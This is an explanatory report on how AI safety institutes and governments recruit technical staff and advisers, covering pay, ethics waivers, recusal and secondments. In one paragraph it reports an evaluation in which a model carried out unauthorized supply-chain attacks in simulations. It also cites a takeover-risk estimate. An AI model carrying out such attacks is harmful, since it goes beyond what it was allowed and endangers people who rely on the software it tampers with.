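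Of the three kinds of experience, only training a frontier model requires a job at a lab. People can learn to test or attack models at a university, a security firm or an independent evaluator. An institute therefore needs to hire only some of its staff from the labs.

An institute can also build some of its recruits' knowledge into lasting tools. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop, which keeps repeating a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough. Experienced testers do roughly this by instinct, and the institute can keep using the tool after its authors leave. Recruits usually can't share their old lab's secrets, because they are still bound by its confidentiality agreement.

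### How UK AISI hired its researchers

UK AISI recruited senior people from the labs within months of its founding. In February 2024 it announced that Geoffrey Irving would be its research director and that it had also appointed an Oxford professor (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, 2024). Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had worked in machine learning for a decade and had led one team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind. He later became the institute's chief scientist. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became its chief technology officer and also advised the prime minister on AI.

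The AI Security Institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government", and some of its hiring looks unusual for a civil service. Governments normally advertise a defined vacancy. The institute's *Expression of Interest* instead invites researchers whose ideas don't fit any of its current projects to get in touch, in case a suitable role comes up. The institute may also be able to hire people of any nationality, whereas the US civil service is mostly closed to foreigners, which rules out many people who work at American labs.

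The institute can offer researchers access to several companies' models before release, whereas lab employees normally see only their own company's. It also promises freedom from "product pressure" and the chance to publish. Its location probably helped, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its staff could change jobs without moving house.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But its leadership has changed. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September and became vice-chair, and Irving has said he is leaving to start a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. The new director, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and longtime government adviser, as UKTN's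 *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported.

It is hard to tell how much of the institute's work depended on people from the labs. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with helping to build the institute's technical research capability, but governments are usually generous in such announcements. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls the institute his favorite job so far and thinks it did much to sharpen discussion of AI risks inside the British government. He was well placed to know, but he was also describing his own work.

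Only limited evidence shows whether the AI Security Institute has been lenient toward its leaders' former employers. In late September 2026, while Leung was still chief technology officer, it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An institute protecting OpenAI would have had good reason to withhold that result. The institute has also expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind, Irving's former employer. The partnership could give government researchers better access to DeepMind's work, but it could also make them reluctant to criticize the company. Nothing suggests that Irving's history with DeepMind influenced the agreement.

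### The pay gap

UK AISI narrows the gap with lab salaries by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. Its advertised scale in 2026 is:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
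| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles the base salary. The institute also pays 28.97 percent of the base salary into a pension, bringing the total at that level to about £167,000. A promotion from level 6 to level 7 raises only the allowance, so it doesn't increase the pension contribution.

A salary of £145,000, about $195,000 at October 2026 exchange rates, is very good for a civil servant but poor for a leading AI researcher. It is close to the top of the ordinary US federal scale. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that experienced researchers and engineers had received packages as high as $10 million, about 51 times that salary. The $10 million figure is more than two years old and was extreme even then, so it's a poor guide to what a typical recruit gives up. But a researcher whose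 lab package was worth $600,000 a year would take a pay cut of about two-thirds.

US agencies have several ways to hire specialists outside the ordinary process, but these help more with speed than with pay:

- Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants when there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. It doesn't raise the salary.
- A recruitment bonus can normally add up to 25 percent of salary for each year that the recruit agrees to stay, for up to four years.
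- Critical pay authority can raise the salary for a few exceptionally important jobs to about $250,000. The agency needs permission from the government's central personnel office.

Even at $250,000, the researcher on $600,000 would lose more than half her pay.

CAISI would also have trouble using more generous rules, because its $10 million annual budget is no larger than the biggest individual package Lazzaro mentioned. If each specialist cost $250,000 in salary and benefits, the budget would cover 40 of them and leave nothing for computing. UK AISI could pay 100 technical staff at the top of its scale, with pensions, using about a quarter of its £66 million.

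Lazzaro suggested that governments could appeal to researchers' consciences instead. Her main example was Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety and took much the same job at Anthropic. His move shows that safety can influence which lab a researcher chooses, but he didn't have to accept a government salary. Irving is a better example because he did accept one.

If people take the pay cut out of conscience, the institutes will tend to attract those most worried about AI. These recruits may be less inclined than most lab staff to favor the industry. They may also agree about which dangers matter, and colleagues who disagree may resent it.

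### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office needs technical staff at least as badly as UK AISI does, because it has to enforce the law as well as test models. In 2024 the European Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff. Because that number included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, far fewer would be able to examine a model themselves.

The AI Office's hiring rules are also less flexible. The Commission has recruited technology specialists as contract agents, who can generally stay in such posts for no more than six years under EU rules. Their pay follows scales that apply across the EU institutions, so the office can't simply add an allowance as UK AISI does. Recruits must normally be EU citizens. A British researcher at Google DeepMind in London could join UK AISI but would need an exception to join the AI Office.

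The AI Act partly makes up for this by letting the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. A scientific panel also advises the AI Office, and its members must be independent of all AI developers. This keeps current lab employees off the panel, which prevents the most obvious conflicts of interest but also excludes the people with the most recent experience of training frontier models.

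### The objections to Paul Christiano

The first well-known dispute over a US appointment was about Paul Christiano's beliefs rather than his former employer. In April 2024, the Commerce Department announced his appointment as head of AI safety at what is now CAISI. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

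Few people had better technical qualifications than Christiano. At OpenAI, he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, where he launched a project to test frontier models. That project later moved to METR.

A month before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign if he got the job. They reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be a priority. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources and didn't identify them as NIST employees, so it's unclear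 how many people objected or how seriously they meant to resign.

The concern behind the story was reasonable, though, because NIST's reputation rests on careful measurement and Christiano would be testing for dangers that were still largely hypothetical. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that he understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive. But he pointed out that President Biden's executive order included work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which he considered Christiano "extremely qualified."

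Recusal can't do much about an official's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe will probably want to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons before testing whether it discriminates in hiring, whichever company built it. That choice could reflect bias or the expert judgment the government hired them for. In Christiano's case, the president had already made testing for biological weapons risks a priority.

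### Two accounts of Collin Burns's removal

Burns was appointed to lead CAISI in April 2026. According to the trade publication MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, he had already become director when officials asked him to resign because the White House had realized that he had worked for Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave a different account. According to Mitchell in The Daily Signal, the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's article originally said Burns would leave CAISI, but a later version removed this.

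The accounts conflict over whether Burns had started the job, but their explanations for why he lost it may be compatible. The official's polite explanation doesn't rule out that the department chose Fall because the White House objected to Burns. In November, ABC News was still reporting that the director had been "hired and then fired within days."

The Post's explanation is plausible because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused it unrestricted use of its technology. It is a little strange, though, that the White House would "realize" only later where Burns had worked, since it was his most recent job. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, was also a conventional choice to lead a scientific agency. He resigned about three months later.

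### Bias towards an industry or towards one company

Someone who comes from a lab might favor AI companies in general, or might favor only her former employer. In the second case, she might be lenient with Anthropic and as strict as anyone with OpenAI, or even stricter, since the two compete. (A researcher who left on bad terms could also be unfair to her old employer.)

Recusal works much better against a bias towards one company than against a bias towards the whole industry. Suppose an institute has 12 specialists, four from each of three labs, and each stays out of tests of her former employer's models. Eight people are then available to test any one lab's models. If all 12 had come from the same lab, nobody could test its models. Hiring from several labs makes recusal practical, but it doesn't help if all 12 share the industry's view of what counts as an acceptable risk. To counter that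 shared view, an institute needs some staff who have never worked at a lab, and must publish enough for outsiders to check its judgment.

A director is harder to recuse than a specialist. Burns could have left decisions about Anthropic's models to a deputy, but he would still have set CAISI's priorities, including which dangers it tested for first. Recusal would also have kept him out of some of CAISI's most important work, such as testing Anthropic's safeguards during the export-control dispute two months later. So there was a reasonable case for choosing someone else, even if nobody doubted Burns's honesty.

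However, the administration doesn't seem to have worried about bias towards the industry as a whole. Michael Kratsios had come from Scale AI to run the White House's science office, and the Post's account mentions Burns's time at Anthropic but not his time at OpenAI. If the White House objected to Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, it was applying a political test rather than managing a conflict of interest.

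Such a test could worsen bias towards particular companies. If CAISI can't hire from Anthropic, it will have to recruit more of its lab-trained staff from Anthropic's competitors, and those people will be testing Anthropic's models. It could also deter researchers at every lab, because anyone willing to take the pay cut now also has to consider that her old employer might fall out with the White House soon after she starts.

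## Part-time government advisers with AI interests

A part-time government adviser may be able to keep a job and shares at an AI lab, whereas a lab researcher who joins CAISI full time has to leave the job and will probably have to sell the shares. US law calls such an adviser a special government employee, someone an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Congress created the category in 1962 so that agencies could get occasional help from scientists and business people who wouldn't give up their careers to provide it.

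### How the lighter rules work

A limit of 130 days allows an adviser to work two and a half days a week all year. Under guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, a day counts if the government pays her for it or if she does more than trivial work. A two-hour meeting therefore counts as a whole day, while a short phone call may not count at all. The limit applies to the number of days the agency expected her to work when it appointed her. If the agency made an honest estimate and she exceeds the limit, she generally keeps her status until the 365-day period ends.

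The Justice Department tells its staff that these advisers follow most of the ordinary ethics rules, "sometimes in a less restrictive way." The main differences are:

| | Full-time employee | Special government employee |
|---|---|---|
| Financial conflicts (section 208) | Must stay out unless exempt or holding a waiver | The same, but advisory committee members can get an easier waiver |
| Private pay for government work | Illegal | Legal |
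| Acting for others before the government | Illegal on almost any federal matter | Illegal on specific cases she has worked on and, after 60 days' service, on any pending at her agency |
| Financial disclosure | Public for senior staff | Usually confidential |
| One-year cooling-off period for senior staff | Applies | Applies only if she served at least 60 days in her last year |
| Tax deferral on a sale the government requires | Available | Not available |

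An adviser in a senior post who works more than 60 days a year normally has to file a public financial report. But the test depends on the post's grade or pay, so an unpaid adviser can have a lot of influence and still file confidentially.

The easier waiver is for members of federal advisory committees, which advise the government but can't make decisions for it. An ordinary waiver requires the adviser's interest to be small. For a committee member, an official only has to certify that the government's need for her outweighs the potential conflict, so he can let her take part even if he acknowledges that her stake is huge.

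Committee members also need no waiver to advise on industry-wide matters if their only interest is an outside job and the matter would affect their employer and its competitors alike. This exemption doesn't cover shares. An engineer at one of many data-center companies could advise without a waiver on a rule for all of them, but not if she also held $1 million of her employer's stock.

### David Sacks's waivers

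Donald Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his AI and crypto czar in December 2024. Sacks agreed to take the unpaid job if he could keep working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). He helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, worked to remove limits on selling American chips abroad, and struck a deal to send 500,000 AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. He also helped shape a December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

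The White House gave Sacks two waivers. The first, dated March 5, 2025, covered crypto. The passage quoted in The Lever covers only matters of "general applicability", meaning rules and policies for the whole industry, though The Lever called it a "blanket" waiver. The waiver wouldn't have let him work on a contract with one company he partly owned. The Times dates the second waiver, which covered AI, to March as well, but the White House didn't post it online until June, when Axios (2025) reported on it.

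Both waivers rested on a finding that his remaining investments were "not so substantial" as to influence his government work. For crypto, the White House counsel said his stakes in private digital-asset companies made up less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets, according to Senator Warren's letter to the ethics office, which the Senate Banking Committee posted. A small percentage can be a lot of money for a rich adviser. If his investments were worth $1 billion, 3.8 percent would be $38 million, or 760 times the $50,000 in listed shares that an ordinary official can keep while writing rules for an industry.

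The Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, directly or through Craft, and linked at least 449 of them to AI. The AI waiver classed only 11 of those as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 of the 449 had "AI" in their names. The White House's labels look too narrow. The Times may also have counted too broadly, because it included companies that promoted AI products on their websites, which most software companies had good reason to do by 2025.

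The value of Sacks's stakes matters more than the number of companies, but his public filings don't give the value of the stakes he kept. They also omit the dates he sold the others, so outsiders can't tell whether he still had a stake in a company when he worked on a policy that affected it.

The clearest example of a possible gain comes from crypto. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady price. Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, which works with companies that issue stablecoins and said its service fit the new rules perfectly. At BitGo's 2023 valuation, that stake was worth more than $130 million, though only part of it would have belonged to Sacks. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, replied that the act contained no specific benefit for BitGo. That may be true, but a law can help a whole industry without singling out one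 company, and his crypto waiver allowed this kind of conflict.

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025). The comparison is fair in one respect, since a valid waiver permits conduct that would otherwise be a crime under section 208.

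### The case for Sacks

Sacks says the job cost him money. He and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own (Weiss, 2025). The White House said he was also selling his stakes in Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, and that he had started or completed the sale of over 99 percent of the holdings that might raise a concern.

The tax rules make his claim more plausible. A full-time official can defer tax on sales the government requires, but a special government employee can't. If nearly all of Sacks's $85 million was profit, he would have owed about $20 million in federal tax at the top rate. He also gave up any later gains on what he sold. Whether he lost money overall depends on how the investments he kept performed, which can't be worked out without their values.

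Sacks also points out that the Office of Government Ethics approved his waivers. According to Hoffman, the office decided which types of AI company Sacks had to sell and which he could keep. The office's approval would normally be a strong defense, but Trump had fired its director a month before the first waiver.

Many in the technology industry defended him, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Fortune, 2025). But they too had an interest in his policies, so their support is weak evidence in his favor. The White House called his insights "an invaluable asset", and it would have had trouble finding someone who knew the industry as well but had no financial stake in it.

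Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest critics, cared less about the investments. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he told NPR. Sacks believed that the United States would win if the whole world ran on American AI, and he might well have pushed for chip exports even with no financial stake in AI. He clearly had a conflict of interest, since he wouldn't have needed waivers otherwise, but capture is harder to show because Trump had his own reasons for wanting to sell chips.

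### How many days Sacks worked

In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked. If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached his 130th on July 25, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office (2025). By the date of the letter there had been 167 business days, so he would have needed to take at least 37 off to stay within 130 days.

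Craft said that he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. If he worked for the government on half the business days, his total by then would have been about 84, well within the limit. But a day in California also counts if he spent part of it on substantial White House business. The members of Congress asked about this, and outsiders could not check his total without a public count.

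Sacks left the post on March 26, 2026, 14 months after the inauguration, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. He hadn't served his 130 days consecutively, according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. His 14 months in the job don't prove that he broke the 130-day limit, because days are counted over any 365-day period rather than the whole appointment.

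### The President's Council of Advisors

Sacks went on to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios. The council can advise on technology well beyond AI but has no power to make policy. Trump appointed its first members the day before Sacks left. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen.

Huang's fortune is mostly Nvidia shares, so nobody could plausibly call his interest in chip policy too small to matter. If he serves as a special government employee, as members of such committees often do, he could still get the easier waiver. He might not need a waiver for much of the council's work, because section 208 doesn't cover general advice, such as a recommendation to spend more on science.

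It is unclear how much influence Sacks lost. Axios reported in June that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing Sacks's work inside the White House. But in September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI. (He told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic.") A limit on working days does little to restrict an adviser whose power comes from the president listening to him, since the president can still phone him.

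### Paul Christiano at CAISI and OpenAI

The Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano in 2024 to lead its tests of frontier models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

He kept his government job. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he was a senior technical adviser at CAISI and would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described his CAISI work in the past tense, but he would have had no reason to promise recusal if he had left. The announcement doesn't specify whether he is a special government employee.

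The law required at least part of this recusal. Under Section 208, the financial interests of any organization an official helps to direct count as his own. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about a quarter of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Christiano does not personally own any of that stake, but he has a duty to the foundation as one of its directors.

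The recusal from evaluating other companies' models also makes sense. A bad result for Google or Anthropic could help OpenAI, and a tester may see a competitor's model months before its release. Christiano has presumably seen some models before release already. He can't legally pass on a company's trade secrets, but he will still remember which attacks worked on its models.

It's less clear what work Christiano can still do for CAISI. Testing models is the center's main technical job and was the reason the government hired him. CAISI also writes guidance on how to measure what AI can do, and a promise to stay out of "evaluations" is hardest to interpret there. If he helped choose a method that CAISI later used on OpenAI's models, he could influence all of those tests without taking part in any. If he also stayed out of choosing methods, he would have very little left to do on frontier models.

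He could still explain new research to colleagues, help interview job candidates or tell an official whether an alarming paper was any good. In an office this small, a day a week of this work might be worth having. But a consultant with no government post could do most of it, and CAISI can no longer use one of the country's most experienced testers for testing.

OpenAI may have gained more from the arrangement than CAISI did, and Christiano might not see that as a problem. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thought he could help if OpenAI rose to the occasion. If he is right about the danger, a seat on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety could easily matter more than another person working at CAISI.

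In November, after joining OpenAI's board, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent and said of the labs' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. This is good evidence that his role at OpenAI hasn't silenced him. The recusal is still necessary, because Google would have reason to object to an OpenAI director testing its models, however frank he was about OpenAI.

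### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They were to advise the Army on technology for about 120 hours a year.

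The law classifies reserve officers as special government employees while they are on active duty for training, so section 208 applies to them. The Army said the four wouldn't work on projects involving their employers or share information with them. Their finances remain private because officers below the rank of general or admiral don't have to file public financial reports.

Three days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI. Later that summer, the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Neither deal is evidence that the new officers acted improperly. Officials must have been preparing the OpenAI contract before Weil took his oath, and the Palantir agreement largely combined existing contracts.

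The greater risk, which Eric Schmidt's Pentagon board also raised, is that an officer who advises the Army to buy more commercial AI can help his employer even if he stays out of every contract. A colonel might also find it awkward to question a vendor's claims if one of the vendor's executives is a fellow officer.

### Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the 130-day category. Ministers can appoint part-time advisers directly and agree terms with them, including which holdings they must sell.

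In June 2023, the government chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce that became UK AISI. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and had just published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to build superhuman AI. The government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built either foundation models (the large general-purpose models that the taskforce would examine) or safety tools for them. He stayed a partner at the venture capital firm Plural, so he kept an interest in technology start-ups generally.

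Matt Clifford wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, and then advised the prime minister on carrying it out. He was also chair of Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups. He could easily have stayed out of a decision about one of those companies, but a plan to expand the whole AI industry could help many of them at once.

### Comparing power, interests and recusal

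| Adviser | Power | Interest | What the public can see | How officials handled the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, as czar | Shaped national policy and had direct access to the president | Hundreds of technology investments | Waivers and a list of holdings, without their values | Partial sale, waivers for the rest |
| Christiano | Advises a testing center | A director's duty to OpenAI's largest nonprofit shareholder | His board seat and a one-sentence recusal | Recusal from OpenAI and all evaluations |
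| Detachment 201 | Advises the Army, a major customer | Jobs at AI companies, some of them contractors | Names and employers | Recusal from employers' projects |
| Hogarth | Led a new testing body | Stakes in AI start-ups | A summary of what he agreed to sell | Sale of stakes in model developers |

Sacks had by far the most power of these advisers, and the White House relied on waivers for him, while Christiano, CAISI's adviser, relied on recusal. Favoritism doesn't fully explain the difference, because recusal is least practical for the advisers who could do the most harm. An AI czar who recused himself from everything that might affect 449 companies would have nothing left to do, whereas CAISI can still test models without Christiano.

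For a job that broad, selling the shares works better, as Hogarth's case suggests, and it leaves the adviser free to do the work. But a part-time adviser in the United States can't defer the tax on the sale, so selling costs him more than it would cost a full-time official with the same shares. Congress could change that by letting special government employees apply for certificates of divestiture, perhaps on condition that they publish the value of whatever they keep.

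## Secondments, details and fellowships

A person can work full time in a government office while a university, a charity or a company keeps her old job open and sometimes pays her. The British usually call this a secondment, and US agencies call some forms of it a detail. She doesn't have to choose between government and her career, but someone outside government may still have influence over her.

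### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The main legal route in the United States is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, which lets federal agencies exchange staff with state, local and tribal governments, universities and certain other organizations. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office, explains how an exchange works in its guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

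CAISI can borrow a university researcher who has held a career position at the university for at least 90 days, which rules out students and people in temporary research posts. The researcher, CAISI and the university sign a written agreement, and CAISI doesn't need OPM's approval. The assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. After four continuous years, the researcher has to return to the university for at least 12 months before another agency can borrow them.

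CAISI could bring in a university employee on a temporary federal appointment, which would make her a federal employee on federal pay, or on a detail, which would leave her the university's employee for most purposes. Either way, she could run a project and assign work to the team, but she couldn't rate or discipline federal staff.

The agency and the university negotiate who pays, and the government can cover all, some or none of the cost. On some details, the university keeps paying the professor's normal salary and the agency reimburses it. A professor who earns $280,000, well above the ordinary federal scale, could therefore work for the government without a pay cut. OPM advises that whoever benefits most should normally bear most of the cost, but an agency with little money may readily accept free staff. If nonprofits lent CAISI ten researchers who each cost $220,000 a year, without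 reimbursement, the loan would be worth 22 percent of its budget.

The main ethics statutes apply to a university employee who joins a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), whether on a detail or an appointment. Section 208 treats her university's financial interests as her own, so she would have to stay out of a decision to give it a grant. It doesn't treat the interests of the university's donors this way. Section 209 bans outside pay for government work, but her ordinary salary is legal because the IPA provides for the university to keep paying her. A bonus for taking the assignment would probably be illegal.

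Either side can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if she stops being the university's employee. If the university dismissed her, she would therefore also lose her position at CAISI. The university might never consider doing this, but a federal employee's former employer has no such power.

### Why labs can't usually lend staff

*Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (eCFR, 2006) limits the "other organizations" that can take part to associations of state and local governments or their officials, federally funded research centers, and nonprofits. A nonprofit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is providing services such as research, advice or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. It must send its founding documents and proof of its tax status to the agency, which decides whether it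 is eligible.

Anthropic can't qualify under the IPA because it is a for-profit company, even though its charter commits it to a public benefit. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but it would have to show that serving governments was one of its principal functions, and OpenAI's researchers work for the company rather than the foundation. Congress allows some exceptions outside the IPA. For instance, the Defense Department can borrow company employees through a talent exchange in which the company keeps paying them.

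The barrier is also lower than it looks, because 90 days is short and eligibility under the IPA depends on a person's current employer, not past ones. A researcher could leave a lab in January, take a career post at an eligible think tank and be on loan to an agency by May. She would still have to deal with any lab shares she owned, and the impartiality rule would normally keep her off cases involving the lab for a year.

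### Company managers in the Tech Force

In December 2025, OPM launched the US Tech Force, which mostly recruits early-career technologists for two-year stints in federal agencies. It also takes engineering managers from partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), OPM was recruiting more than 100 of these managers. They take unpaid leave from their companies and become full-time federal employees, so the companies are not lending staff in the IPA's sense.

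If a manager's company shares kept vesting while she worked for the government, they might count as illegal outside pay. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a legal opinion that OPM requested, concluded that shares awarded before she entered government could generally keep vesting. The company would be rewarding her past work and encouraging her to return, rather than paying her for government service.

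A manager with $600,000 of shares that vest quarterly over three years would receive $200,000 of them during a year in government, more than her federal salary.

The opinion depends on the company offering the same benefits to people who take leave for comparable reasons, and choosing its nominees only after making any discretionary stock awards. Otherwise it might appear to be paying people to enter government service. The Justice Department also assumed a large, publicly traded company that doesn't depend heavily on federal contracts. Neither OpenAI nor Palantir fits that description well, because OpenAI was still private at the time and Palantir has long earned a large share of its revenue from government.

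OPM asked the department to assume that the managers would stay out of any matter affecting their own companies. That could be difficult, since one of the Tech Force's aims is to get agencies using AI. A manager from OpenAI could write software that runs on a model somebody else picked, but she couldn't help choose between OpenAI and Google. She probably shouldn't help write the requirements either, as the JEDI contract showed. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" there.

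Fortune (2026) reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, promised guardrails against such conflicts. He has faced a complaint about his own finances. The watchdog group CREW alleges in *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest* that he had a financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner.

Tech Force has grown more slowly than OPM planned. By May 2026 it had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), Kupor said in November that about 500 were at work, against a goal of 1,000 for the first cohort. An Energy Department official blamed lengthy onboarding, and an official at another agency blamed the federal hiring preference for veterans. Still, 500 is about twice the number the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired in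 a year, by the count in LawAI's *US Tech Force*. But it is a small fraction of the more than 20,000 technologists the Trump administration had pushed out in 2025, by Nextgov/FCW's count.

The total of 500 doesn't separate company managers from other recruits. How much these managers will want to please their companies may depend on whether they can return to them. Kupor told FedScoop that each company would decide whether to take its people back, though he expected most to treat the posting as career development.

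### Fellowships

A fellowship program finds people with technical knowledge, pays them or arranges their pay, and places them in a government office for a year or two. Three American programs matter most for AI policy:

| Program | Who applies | Where fellows work | Main source of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), since 1973 | Scientists and engineers, mostly with doctorates | Congress and federal agencies | Scientific societies for Congress, host agencies elsewhere |
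| TechCongress, since 2016 | Technologists | Congress | Foundations and other donors |
| Horizon, since 2022 | People who know AI, biotechnology or a similar field | Congress, agencies and think tanks | Philanthropies |

The programs choose fellows through applications and interviews. Fellows then usually interview with several offices, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Much of the appeal is that an office with little money for staff gets an expert at little or no cost.

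Outside funding is simplest in Congress, because sections 208 and 209 cover the executive branch, not Congress. A foundation can pay for a fellow in a senator's office if the arrangement meets the Senate's ethics rules. To work in a federal agency, a fellow needs another legal basis, such as an IPA agreement.

AAAS has placed several thousand fellows in government, and TechCongress more than a hundred. Some went on to longer careers there. Rush Holt, a physicist who was a congressional science fellow in the 1980s, later won a seat in Congress, and the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian joined Senator Ron Wyden's staff after a TechCongress fellowship.

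### A British scheme

GovAI, a London nonprofit that studies how to govern AI, runs a program that combines features of a fellowship and a secondment. It gives research scholars one-year posts and lends some of them to public bodies, part time or full time. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 15 scholars in 2025. Secondment hosts included the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which UK AISI belongs to, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. Scholars who left that year went to Microsoft, UK AISI and a think tank.

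GovAI also runs three-month research fellowships, and about 60 percent of their alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. Recent alumni have gone to UK AISI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In the same year, GovAI advised frontier labs on their safety frameworks, which set out when a model would be too dangerous and what the company would do about it. A scholar on secondment could therefore advise a department on companies that her colleagues were also advising. The companies and the government value GovAI's advice for much the same reason, and few people can give it.

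Secondments in Britain extend beyond universities and nonprofits. In July 2025, ministers announced a fellowship that would place AI engineers in government for a year. Meta, the parent company of an AI lab, funded it with a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the national center for data science and AI.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

One of GovAI's funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It argued that the network was pushing fears of an AI catastrophe to the top of the agenda, and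 that this could crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies.

Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy also provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

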